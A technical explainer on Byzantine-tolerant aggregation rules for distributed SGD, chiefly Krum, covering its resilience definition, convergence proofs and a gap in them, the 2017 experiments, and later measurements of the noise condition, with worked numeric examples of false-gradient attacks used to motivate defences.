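# Krum and other Byzantine-tolerant aggregation rules in non-convex training: what they guarantee and where they fail

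## Distributed training, false gradients and what convergence means for a non-convex loss

Byzantine-tolerant aggregation rules combine the results of many machines that train one machine-learning model together, when some of those machines may return false results. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on its data. It usually relies on the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss in each parameter. Each machine computes a gradient on its own data, and the parameters then move a small step against the average of these gradients. Because one extreme gradient can ruin an average, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), from EPFL in Lausanne, proposed a replacement called Krum, and a family of related rules followed. The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982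 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

Training is normally divided among many processors. In data-parallel training, copies of the model process different slices of the data, exchange gradients and apply the same update. Meta combined data parallelism with three other ways of splitting the computation to train Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs, and the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Those interruptions were easy to notice, but hardware faults can also cause silent data corruption, in which a wrong number enters the update without triggering an alarm. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, cite an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such events could affect training every one to two weeks. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025),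 in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied machines that a cloud provider had pulled from production for this defect. The errors in their gradients were mostly small, yet models trained on them could end up at different optima from models trained on healthy machines, and the loss sometimes spiked. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, add divergence and stalled progress to the possible outcomes.

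Other false gradients could be deliberate, and this risk grows when strangers can join a training run. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet with open participation. A validator tests contributions by measuring the loss on small batches of data before and after applying them. The system then rescales the accepted updates relative to their median length and averages them.

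### One round of training

Let x be the vector of the model's d parameters, and let Q(x) be the model's loss averaged over the data. Training uses one server and n workers. Round t of distributed stochastic gradient descent (SGD) goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to all workers.
2. Each honest worker i draws a random sample of data, a mini-batch, computes the gradient Vᵢ of the loss on that sample, and sends it back.
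3. The server applies an aggregation rule F to the n vectors. In ordinary training F is the mean.
4. The server takes a step: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where γₜ is a small positive number, the learning rate.

This is the protocol of Blanchard and colleagues (2017). *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) still uses it, but also lets workers send a running average of their past gradients. If a worker sends nothing, the server in the 2017 version substitutes a zero vector. In large data-centre runs, the machines often compute the mean among themselves without a server, but the arithmetic is the same.

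A mini-batch gradient is only an estimate. The proofs assume that it is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the true gradient ∇Q(x). The gradient noise σ² is its expected squared distance from the true gradient, summed over all d coordinates. Blanchard and colleagues write this sum as dσ², so that their σ measures the noise per coordinate, and in high dimension the two are far apart. With a million parameters and a deviation of 0.001 in each, the whole vector typically lies at distance √1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1 from the true gradient. Larger mini-batches help, but slowly: a tenfold cut in the deviation takes a batch a hundred times as large. The noise matters here because honest vectors scatter, and a false vector inside the scatter looks like an honest one. (The early proofs also assume that all honest workers sample from the same data; without that, training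 runs into error floors, which researchers worked out from 2022 on.)

The other standing assumption is smoothness, a limit on how fast the gradient can change. A loss is L-smooth if ‖∇Q(x) − ∇Q(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. Without such a limit, the gradient at one point would not help predict the loss one step away.

### What a Byzantine worker can and cannot do

Up to f of the n workers are Byzantine, and the server does not know which. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) describes the adversary who controls them. The adversary knows the server's data and code, including the aggregation rule, as well as the state of every worker and every message. It can therefore wait for the honest gradients and then choose all f false vectors together. It can act only by submitting these vectors, which can take any value. It cannot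 alter the server or the honest workers, submit vectors in another worker's name, or delay messages. The server is trustworthy, and in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), as in most of this literature, workers communicate only with the server.

Hardly any real attacker would have such a full view. But a guarantee against this adversary also covers every weaker one, as well as accidental faults such as a broken chip. The full view may also help an attacker less than it seems, since anyone with a sample of the data can estimate the honest gradient, as El Mhamdi and colleagues point out. In a training run that anyone can join, the limit on f is probably the shakier assumption, because one person may enrol many machines.

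The classical remedy for faulty machines is to have all of them repeat the same computation and compare results. Blanchard and colleagues reject this because it gives up the whole gain from dividing the work. A server with its own clean data can test each contribution, roughly as the Covenant validator does, but Ruan and colleagues observe that such data is often unavailable. Krum and related rules need neither repeated computation nor clean data, because they use only the n vectors.

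### Why averaging fails

Suppose the server computes a weighted sum, F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, with no weight equal to zero. The mean is the case in which every λᵢ is 1/n. Let worker n be Byzantine, and let U be any vector whatever. Worker n sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

The honest terms cancel in the sum, so F = U, which proves the first lemma of Blanchard and colleagues. For example, suppose there are ten workers and one parameter. Nine honest workers each send 1, and the adversary wants the mean to be −1. It sends −19, which makes the mean (9 − 19)/10 = −1, so the parameter moves by the same amount as it would have without the attack, but in the opposite direction. Unequal weights change only the size of the number the adversary must send. Giving the adversary a weight of zero would stop the attack, but the server would have to know which worker is the adversary.

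A faulty worker needs to know the other workers' vectors to control the average exactly, but it can damage the average without knowing them. Xia and colleagues describe how one flipped bit changes a number in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training. If bit j of the exponent flips from 0 to 1, the number grows by a factor of 2 to the power 2ʲ. For j = 4 the factor is 65,536, and for the top bit, j = 7, it is about 3 × 10³⁸, which produces an error too large for any realistic number of honest workers to dilute.

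The lemma does not apply if the server rescales the vectors, because the weights then depend on what the workers send. If the server in the example shortened the −19 to the median length of 1, the mean would be 0.8 instead of −1. This limits one worker's influence but does not eliminate it.

### Why the proofs aim at a small gradient

Evaluating a rule that resists false vectors requires a standard of success. For a convex loss, the standard can be a zero gradient, because any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. This follows from convexity, which means that the graph never lies below any of its tangents: Q(y) ≥ Q(x) + ⟨∇Q(x), y − x⟩ for all x and y, where the angle brackets denote the scalar product. If the gradient at x is zero, this becomes Q(y) ≥ Q(x) for every y. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so a point where the gradient is zero need not be a global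 minimum.

Gradient descent can converge to a point with a much higher loss than the minimum, even in one variable. The loss Q(x) = 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² + 32 has slope 12x(x + 1)(x − 2), which is zero at −1, 0 and 2, where the loss is 27, 32 and 0 respectively. With small steps, gradient descent from any negative starting point ends at x = −1, and it can't tell from the slopes near there that the loss is much lower at x = 2.

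Finding the better point generally requires a search, which is infeasible in high dimensions. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) cites a classical result by Nemirovski and Yudin for functions of d parameters whose first p derivatives change at a limited rate. In the worst case, the number of evaluations needed to guarantee a loss within ε of the lowest possible grows at least like (1/ε)^(d/p). With p = 1, ε = 0.1 and 100 parameters, that is on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations.

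Finding a point with a small gradient takes far less computation. On an L-smooth loss, a step of gradient descent with learning rate 1/L lowers the loss by at least ‖∇Q(x)‖²/(2L). As long as the gradient is longer than ε, each step lowers the loss by more than ε²/(2L). The total decrease cannot exceed Δ, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one, so within 2LΔ/ε² steps gradient descent must reach a point whose gradient has length ε or less. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound.

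Arjevani, Carmon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that any method working from noisy gradients needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ of them in the worst case, and that plain SGD achieves this. Halving ε therefore takes sixteen times as many gradients, compared with four times as many steps when there is no noise.

Theorems for the noisy case usually bound an average. Ruan and colleagues bound the expected squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds. If that average is small, the run passed through some nearly flat points, but the last point need not be one of them. Blanchard and colleagues call it "generally hopeless" to prove convergence to a local minimum even without Byzantine workers, and they aim to prove convergence to a flat region instead. Roberts and Smyth later gave a shorter proof, also for a stationary point, in *A Simplified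 Convergence Theory for Byzantine Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022).

"Convergence" can also mean only that the loss approaches some value. *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) notes that a loss that keeps falling and cannot go below zero must do this, but the value may well be high. Even the common statement that every limit point is stationary allows for several limit points, or none.

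### Minima, saddles and curvature

A point where the gradient is zero is a first-order stationary point. It need not be a minimum or a maximum. The standard example, which appears in *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017), is Q(x, y) = x² − y². The gradient is zero at the origin, but the loss rises along x and falls along y, so the origin is a saddle point.

Gradient descent can appear to have converged when it is only passing near a saddle point. If it starts on this loss at (1, 0.001) with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. After 17 steps the gradient has shrunk from 2 to about 0.06, so a test for "gradient below 0.1" would count the run as converged. After another 21 steps, y has passed 1 and the loss is dropping fast. If the run started at exactly (1, 0), it would approach the saddle and never leave.

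Distinguishing a saddle from a minimum requires information about curvature, which is given by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) defines a second-order stationary point as one where the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so the loss does not curve downward in any direction. In the approximate version, the gradient has length at most ε and no eigenvalue is below −√(ρε), where ρ is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes. A saddle is strict if the Hessian there has at least one negative eigenvalue.

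| Loss | Point | Value of the loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Kind of point | Second-order stationary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² + 32 | x = 2 | 0 | 72 | global minimum | yes |
| 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² + 32 | x = −1 | 27 | 36 | local minimum | yes |
| 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² + 32 | x = 0 | 32 | −24 | local maximum | no |
| x² − y² | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 and −2 | strict saddle | no |

A point can pass the curvature test without being a local minimum. For example, −x⁴ has a maximum at zero, where its second derivative is also zero. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at every saddle point and maximum (the strict-saddle property), the second-order stationary points are exactly the local minima.

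When gradients are exact and uncorrupted, gradient descent can escape strict saddles with little extra computation. Jin and colleagues add a small random perturbation whenever the gradient is small, and prove that gradient descent then reaches an approximate second-order stationary point in about as many steps as it takes to reach a first-order one, up to factors logarithmic in d and 1/ε. Byzantine workers can break this guarantee by making a point near a saddle look like a local minimum, a problem researchers worked on from 2018 to 2021.

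### A small gradient is not yet a good model

The local minimum at x = −1 passes every test in the table, but its loss is 27 and a loss of 0 is attainable elsewhere. Carmon and colleagues write that for arbitrary smooth functions, near-stationarity is "certainly insufficient for any type of optimality". *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) proves that gradient descent from a random start, with a suitable learning rate, does not converge to a strict saddle, and it also cautions that minima can differ widely in loss.

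The structure of some non-convex problems gives reason for optimism. In matrix completion and several other tasks that Jin and colleagues list, every local minimum is a global one, and they cite suggestions that most local minima in large neural networks are about as good as the best. El Mhamdi and colleagues accept this for ordinary training, but deny that it is enough when an adversary can influence which flat region the parameters reach.

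Good models do not always have small gradients, either. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) tracked the gradient through several training runs, computing it on the full data or on very large batches to reduce the noise. On the image set CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT, it shrank under the optimisers that worked well, as the theory predicts. For GPT-2 it hardly shrank, and on the larger image set ImageNet it grew, moving away from the small values that the convergence theorems guarantee, yet both models kept improving. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) found that the gradient more than doubled in length towards the end of a run with a 120-million-parameter language model, but this is weaker evidence about the true gradient because he measured mini-batch gradients, which include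 the noise. None of these runs refutes the theorems, since the bounds hold for the worst case and may take effect only after far more rounds than anyone runs.

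## 2017: Krum and the first proof of convergence

With even one Byzantine worker, averaging cannot guarantee a small gradient, so the server needs another way to turn n vectors into one update. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed outputting one of the received vectors, chosen so that it must lie near the honest ones. They named the rule Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. In *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the version of their paper for NIPS 2017 (now NeurIPS), they argue that Krum is the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed SGD.

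### Why the most central vector is a bad choice

An obvious candidate is the vector closest to all the others, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. Two colluding workers can defeat this rule. For any vector U,

‖U − V₁‖² + … + ‖U − Vₙ‖² = n‖U − M‖² + a constant,

where M is the mean of all n vectors, so the rule always picks the vector nearest to the mean. But the mean is exactly what a Byzantine worker can move. One colluder sends a remote vector to drag the mean away, and the other sends a vector equal to the new mean.

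Suppose five honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and the two colluders send −35.3 and −5. The mean of the seven numbers is −5, so −5 has the smallest sum of squared distances, about 1,102, compared with about 1,337 for 0.8, the best of the honest values. The rule therefore outputs −5, and the parameter moves the wrong way. A lone Byzantine worker can't do this, because it pulls the mean only 1/n of the way towards its own vector. That vector stays further from the mean than the honest vectors do, unless it was already close to them.

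Blanchard and colleagues also considered a majority rule, which looks at every subset of n − f vectors and selects the one with the smallest diameter. This is more robust, but the number of subsets grows rapidly, from 38,760 for 20 workers with f = 6 to about 3 × 10²⁵ for 100 workers with f = 30.

### Krum's score

Krum keeps the idea of small distances but ignores the remote vectors.

1. For each received vector Vᵢ, the server computes the squared distances to all the other vectors.
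2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of them. The sum is the score of Vᵢ.
3. It outputs the vector with the lowest score. In a tie, the worker with the smallest identifier wins.

An honest vector has at least n − f − 1 other honest vectors around it. The score counts only the nearest n − f − 2 vectors, so a distant false vector cannot raise an honest vector's score. Suppose the two Byzantine workers in the example now both send −5. With n = 7 and f = 2, the score counts three neighbours.

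| Vector | Three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 | 0.17 |
| 1.4 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.45 |
| −5 (either one) | −5, 0.8, 0.9 | 68.45 |

Krum outputs 1.0. The honest mean is 1.06, and the plain average of all seven is about −0.67. The two false vectors are at distance zero from each other, but each one's score also includes its distances to two more neighbours, and the nearest are almost six units away. Four identical false vectors would each score zero, and Krum would select one of them, so the server must not set f too low. Krum also picks 1.0 against the earlier attack with −35.3 and −5, because the honest scores stay the same.

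The server computes n(n − 1)/2 distances, which is 190 for 20 workers and about half a million for 1,000. The first paper gives the running time as O(n²(d + log n)), because it has the server sort the distances. In *Brief Announcement*, a short version from July 2017, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues give O(n²d). Their 2020 patent application, *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*, reaches this figure, as an expected time, by selecting the smallest distances without sorting them all. Most importantly, the running time grows only linearly with d. An older method for agreeing on a vector despite Byzantine participants takes time of order nᵈ, which makes it unusable for any neural network.

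### A definition of resilience

Before they could prove anything about Krum, its inventors needed a criterion. Let the honest vectors be independent draws of a random vector G with mean g, the true gradient, and let E denote the expected value. For an angle 0° ≤ α < 90°, a rule with output F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if it meets two conditions whatever the f Byzantine workers send.

- (i) ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0.
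- (ii) For r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of moments of ‖G‖, where the orders of the moments in each product add up to r.

Condition (i) means that the expected step goes downhill, because a small step against F changes the loss by about −γ⟨F, g⟩. Condition (ii) limits the size of the output relative to the size of honest gradients. Without it, a rule could point the right way on average and still occasionally produce a vector so large that it moves the parameters far off course.

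To prove condition (i), it's enough to show that Krum's expected output E F lies within some distance r of g, where r < ‖g‖. The condition then holds with sin α = r/‖g‖.

Proposition 1 of Blanchard and colleagues supplies the distance. Write σ for the square root of the gradient noise. If n > 2f + 2 and η(n, f)·σ < ‖g‖, with

η(n, f)² = 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ],

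then Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, with sin α = η(n, f)·σ/‖g‖.

For n = 20 and f = 6, the bracket is 14 + (72 + 468)/6 = 104, so η² = 208 and η is about 14.4. An honest worker's typical error must then be less than 7% of the length of the true gradient. Using a mini-batch of b examples divides σ² by b. If the typical error of a single-example gradient equals the length of the true gradient, each worker needs more than 208 examples per round. If the error is ten times that length, each worker needs more than 20,800. Batches barely above these sizes meet the condition with α close to 90 degrees, and reducing α to 30 degrees takes four times as many examples.

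| Workers n | Byzantine f | η | Batch size to exceed, if one example's error equals the gradient's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6.3 | 40 |
| 20 | 1 | 6.5 | 42 |
| 20 | 6 | 14.4 | 208 |
| 20 | 8 | 28.4 | 808 |
| 100 | 30 | 59.3 | 3,516 |

The last row is the most problematic for a method meant for large systems. Adding workers reduces the noise in an average of honest gradients. But with Krum and a fixed share of Byzantine workers, η grows in proportion to n, so each worker has to compute a less noisy gradient as more workers join.

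The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Krum did well in the seven-gradient example, although the proposition does not cover it. There, η(7, 2) is about 7.3 and the standard deviation of the honest values is about 0.24, so their product is about 1.8, which exceeds the honest mean of 1.06.

### The proof, and a gap in it

The proof has to bound the distance between Krum's expected output and g. This is fairly easy when Krum picks an honest vector, but harder when it picks a Byzantine one, whose distribution is arbitrary. Blanchard and colleagues compare the output with the average of the honest vectors among the n − f − 2 neighbours that entered its score.

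If the winner is honest, its honest neighbours are the honest vectors nearest to it. The expected squared distance between two independent honest vectors is 2σ², and the distance to the nearest ones is no more than that on average. Since any of the n − f honest vectors could be the winner, the proof sums this bound over all of them, which gives (n − f)·2σ².

If a Byzantine vector wins, its score is no higher than that of any honest vector Vᵢ. The score of Vᵢ may include distances to Byzantine neighbours, which the proof must also bound. Vᵢ has n − f − 2 neighbours, which leaves f + 1 other vectors, at most f of them Byzantine. So at least one honest vector is at least as far from Vᵢ as any of its neighbours, and the distance to this honest vector bounds the distances to all the Byzantine neighbours. The proof therefore bounds the position of a false vector using only distances between honest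 ones. Similarly, the median of a list of numbers with an honest majority always lies between two honest values. The winner has at least n − 2f − 2 honest neighbours, which gives the denominator in η² and explains why n must exceed 2f + 2. Finally, the proof multiplies by f because any of the f Byzantine workers could be the winner.

All of this bounds the distance from Krum's output to the average of its honest neighbours, but the proof requires a bound on the distance to g. Its first line substitutes one distance for the other, on the grounds that every honest vector has mean g. But the data determine which honest workers' vectors become neighbours, so the group is not fixed, and vectors selected for lying close together need not have mean g.

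A small example shows the failure. Let n = 20 and f = 6, and let each of the 14 honest workers send 100 with probability 0.9 and 110 with probability 0.1. Then g = 101 and σ = 3, and 14.4 × 3 is about 43, well below 101, so the proposition's assumptions hold. The Byzantine workers all send 100. At least 13 of the vectors then equal 100, except in fewer than one round in 50,000, so Krum outputs 100 and all its neighbours are 100. The first line of the proof would require the squared distance from the expected output to g (about 1) to be at most the expected squared distance from the output to its neighbours' average (almost 0).

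The example contradicts this step but not the proposition, which allows a squared error of 208 × 9 = 1,872 here. *Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) gives a short repair, which takes the 2017 bound as a bound on the distance to the neighbours' average and adds the missing distance from that average to g. The paper bounds the added distance by summing the squared errors of all n − f honest vectors, which works regardless of how the data select the neighbours. It doesn't present this as a correction, and it credits the resulting lemma to the 2017 paper. For n = 20 and f = 6 the total is 444σ², so the factor rises from 14.4 to about 21, and the batch size in the example above must exceed 444. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) kept the original formula.

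The original factor can be kept in this case, because the proof also multiplies by f unnecessarily. Its bound for a Byzantine winner is the same whichever Byzantine worker wins, and only one can win in a given round. Removing the multiplication lowers 208 to 58, and the repair by Xie and colleagues then raises it to 2 × 58 + 2 × 14 = 144. This corresponds to a factor of 12, below the published 14.4. With a single Byzantine worker, removing the multiplication changes nothing, so this repair makes the factor larger.

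Later proofs avoid the problem by comparing Krum's output with the mean of all the honest vectors, a group that doesn't depend on the data. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) does this for a version of Krum that counts the n − f nearest vectors, including the vector itself. The winning score is at most the average score of the honest vectors, which is at most twice the sum of their squared deviations from their mean. The argument holds for any set of vectors and uses no probability. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had already proved a similar bound in 2022 for an adapted Krum that counts n − f − 1 neighbours. That bound requires only f < n/2, which is slightly weaker than the 2017 requirement of n > 2f + 2. Krum's inventors did not know whether their condition was necessary.

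### From one round to a whole training run

Proposition 1 concerns a single round. Proposition 2 of Blanchard and colleagues covers the whole run. Under its five conditions, the gradient ∇Q(xₜ) converges to zero with probability 1.

- (i) The loss Q is never negative and has three continuous derivatives.
- (ii) The learning rates γₜ add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. For example, γₜ = 1/t qualifies.
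- (iii) Honest gradients are unbiased, and for r = 2, 3 and 4 their r-th moment at x is at most Aᵣ + Bᵣ‖x‖ʳ, for some constants Aᵣ and Bᵣ.
- (iv) For some fixed angle α below 90 degrees, η(n, f)·σ(x) ≤ ‖∇Q(x)‖ · sin α at every x, where σ(x) is the noise at x.
- (v) Far enough from the origin, the gradient is longer than some ε > 0 and makes an angle of at most β with x, where α + β is less than 90 degrees.

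The proof first shows that the parameters stay bounded. Far from the origin, condition (v) makes the gradient point roughly away from it. Krum's expected output is within an angle α of the gradient, so it also points outwards, and a step against it moves the parameters back towards the origin. Random overshoots could still move them outwards, but the effect of each is of order γₜ², and condition (ii) keeps the sum of these effects finite.

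In each round, the expected loss falls by at least a fixed multiple of γₜ‖∇Q(xₜ)‖², apart from another error of order γₜ². The loss cannot fall below zero, so the sum of γₜ‖∇Q(xₜ)‖² over all rounds must be finite. The learning rates add up to infinity, so the gradient cannot stay bounded away from zero. A separate argument shows that the gradient's norm converges, so its limit must be zero.

The first part of this analysis needs the expected output to lie within an angle α of the gradient g. The definition of (α, f)-Byzantine resilience doesn't guarantee this, although Blanchard and colleagues write that the analysis uses no other property of Krum. For example, if g = (1, 0), an expected output of (1, 100) satisfies condition (i) of the definition even with α = 0, but it points more than 89 degrees away from g. This gap doesn't affect Krum, because a bound on the distance to g also bounds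 the angle. For another rule, someone would have to check the angle separately.

Many neural networks use ReLU activations, which have a kink, so their loss does not have the required three derivatives. Condition (v) is easier to meet, for instance by penalizing large parameters. Condition (iv) is a more serious problem than either of these.

### Noise that has to vanish

Condition (iv) must hold at every x, including points where the gradient is zero. At such a point the right-hand side is zero, so the noise must be zero as well. Every honest worker would then have to compute a gradient of exactly zero there, whatever mini-batch it drew. The loss must have at least one stationary point, because condition (v) makes it rise outwards beyond a certain radius, so it has a minimum inside that radius.

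Noise can vanish at a minimum if the model fits every example perfectly, but it usually doesn't vanish. Take one parameter x and two data points, with losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x − 3)². The average loss has its minimum at x = 2, where one example gives a gradient of 1 and the other gives −1. The noise has size 1 everywhere, or 1/√b with a batch of b random draws. For n = 20 and f = 6, condition (iv) therefore fails whenever x is within 14.4/√b of the minimum. This distance shrinks as the batch grows but never reaches zero; it is 1.44 for a batch of 100 and 0.144 for a batch of 10,000.

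In ordinary SGD, the average of honest gradients has the true gradient g as its expectation, however noisy they are, and the errors cancel over many rounds as the learning rate falls. With Byzantine workers, noise becomes a source of bias because the adversary can place its vectors on the same side of the honest ones in every round, producing a consistent error that a smaller learning rate doesn't cancel.

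Krum's inventors saw this, and note that Byzantine workers may exploit the noise wherever ‖∇Q‖ < η(n, f)·σ. They interpret Proposition 2 as a weaker statement, that the parameters reach a basin where the gradient has norm at most η(n, f)·σ and the loss is "almost flat". This reading is sensible, but Proposition 2 doesn't prove it, because the proposition assumes condition (iv) inside the basin too. Even if the parameters reach the basin, they may not stay there.

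Others proved versions of the weaker statement. Xie and colleagues need no condition on the ratio of noise to gradient. For an L-smooth loss and a constant learning rate γ ≤ 1/L, they show that the expected squared gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most

2(Q(x₀) − Q*)/(γT) + Δ,

where Q* is the lowest loss and Δ bounds the expected squared distance between the rule's output and the true gradient. The first term disappears as T grows, but Δ remains. For Krum with n = 20 and f = 6, Δ is 444σ², so the theorem stops being informative once the typical gradient is about 21 times as long as the noise in one worker's vector. A worker at that point can still see the way downhill perfectly well, so this is a generous notion of "flat".

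Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, require the condition on the ratio only where the gradient is longer than a threshold τ. They prove that the smallest expected squared gradient in T rounds is at most the larger of τ² and a term of order (log T)/√T. They relaxed the condition because honest workers can add random noise to their gradients before sending them, to protect private data, and this noise does not fade as training approaches a stationary point. They show that no aggregation rule can then meet the original condition, however little noise the workers add. In their setting τ² must grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters, although larger batches and datasets reduce it. In a later note on the paper, they call (α, f)-Byzantine resilience a restrictive model and refer readers to an analysis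 with a more general definition.

### Using more than one vector

Krum discards all but one of the vectors, so its output is about as noisy as a single worker's gradient. To use more of the workers' gradients, the first paper proposes m-Krum. The server picks a vector with Krum, removes it from the list, and repeats this on the rest until it has m vectors, then averages them. According to Proposition 3, m-Krum has the same angle α as Krum if n is large enough and n − m > 2f + 2.

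The paper only sketches the proof. Each pick applies Krum to a shorter list, so Proposition 1 should apply with n − 1, n − 2 and so on in place of n, and for large n the factor η is smaller for shorter lists. This isn't true for smaller n. With f = 6, η falls as n increases to 31 and only then starts to grow, so if n starts at 20, the fifth pick comes from a list of 16 vectors and has a factor of 19.8 instead of 14.4. The sketch also doesn't address a more basic problem. Proposition 1 assumes that the honest vectors are independent draws with mean g, which stops being true after the first pick because Krum has removed a vector based on its position among the others.

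Running Krum m times also takes m times as much computation. The first paper mentions a faster alternative, which computes the scores once and averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, but leaves its resilience as an open problem. This alternative, MultiKrum, is the version people went on to use. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* gives a bound for an adapted form of MultiKrum, and a bound for MultiKrum itself followed in 2026.

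### The experiments of 2017

The NIPS version added experiments, which the patent application also describes. Blanchard and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers to recognise spam, using 20 workers and mini-batches of 3 emails. In one test, a third of the workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200 in each coordinate. Averaging failed to converge, while Krum learned as well as it did with no Byzantine workers. Without an attack, however, averaging learned faster than Krum.

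Larger batches closed this gap. In a second test, 45% of the workers computed a precise gradient from the whole dataset and sent a large vector in the opposite direction. With batches of 20, Krum under this attack was as accurate after 500 rounds as averaging without an attack. The researchers ran this test on spam and on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and saw a similar pattern with a convolutional network. If this test also used 20 workers, then f was 9 and 2f + 2 equaled n, so Proposition 1 did not apply. MultiKrum, with m = n − f, did best overall. With a third of the workers sending random vectors, it matched averaging without an attack.

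Another variant, "1−p Krum", is unsafe, although it passed the tests. To learn quickly at the start, the server takes the plain average with probability 1/t in round t and uses Krum otherwise. The inventors expected a proof of convergence similar to Krum's, but a single Byzantine worker can move the parameters anywhere whenever the server averages. The server always averages in the first round and does so about seven times in the first 1,000 rounds. Because the sum of 1/t is infinite, it never stops averaging completely.

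In the published NIPS reviews of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), reviewers raised several fair objections. The datasets, of 4,601 emails and 60,000 digits, were too small to need distributed training. One reviewer asked why the batch size was 3, and noted that 500 rounds is early in training, since even with batches of 100 a worker would not have gone through MNIST once. The same reviewer pointed out that setting m = n − f assumes the server knows how many workers are Byzantine. Another voted against the paper because Krum lost so much accuracy when there was no attack, and could not think of a case where a practitioner would accept that loss.

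The attacks are a bigger limitation, because both send vectors far longer than any honest gradient, which a distance-based rule can easily reject. Xie and colleagues repeated this kind of test on MNIST, with 6 false vectors out of 20 and batches of 32. Krum again withstood the attacks, though it trained more slowly than MultiKrum under the scaled-up opposite gradient. But the hard part of the proof deals with a false vector close enough to the honest ones for Krum to select it, and neither attack produces such vectors. The tests also provide little evidence about the theorem's conditions. With batches of 3, n = 20 and f = 6, Proposition 1 would require the gradient on a single email to be within about 12% of the true gradient.

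### How often the noise condition holds

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, measured the ratio of noise to gradient during training. They ran 400 experiments under attack, on MNIST with 51 workers and batches of 83, and on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and batches of 50. Either nearly half or about a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. In 394 of the 400 runs, Krum's condition never held. In the other six, all on CIFAR-10, neither Krum's condition nor the milder one for the marginal median held for more than 4 of the 3,000 steps. The variance was often between 10 and 100 times too large.

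Part of this shortfall may come from the loose proof. With n = 51 and f = 24, the published condition requires the variance to be less than 1/31,206 of the squared gradient. Removing an unnecessary multiplication by f and repairing the gap in the proof relaxes this limit to 1/2,758. With n = 25 and f = 5, though, the published limit is 1/127, and the same changes don't improve it. So the loose constants matter most when nearly half the workers are Byzantine, and they can't explain the failures in the milder settings.

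The requirement comes from having Byzantine workers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say it is nothing new, because SGD would not converge without it even if every worker were honest. But the ε⁻⁴ bound of Arjevani and colleagues shows that plain SGD reaches small gradients under noise of constant size.

The measurements show that the 2017 theorem guaranteed almost nothing about these runs, but not that Krum fails whenever the theorem's condition is violated. The 2019 attacks worked by hiding small deviations in the noise. Using larger batches to reduce that noise is not very practical at this scale. On MNIST, cutting the variance by a factor of 100 would take batches of 8,300 images, so the 51 workers would process 423,300 images per step, about seven times the whole training set.

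## 2018: marginal median, mean-around-median and corruption spread across coordinates

Krum accepts or rejects each vector as a whole, which makes sense if all the false numbers come from a few Byzantine workers and every other vector reaches the server intact. In February 2018, Cong Xie, Oluwasanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta dropped that assumption in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* and let false numbers appear anywhere among the received gradients. They proposed three median-based aggregation rules, two of which work on one coordinate at a time.

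### Three medians and a trimmed mean

- The geometric median is the point v that minimises ‖v − V₁‖ + … + ‖v − Vₙ‖. The distances are not squared, so every vector pulls on v with the same force, however far away it lies.
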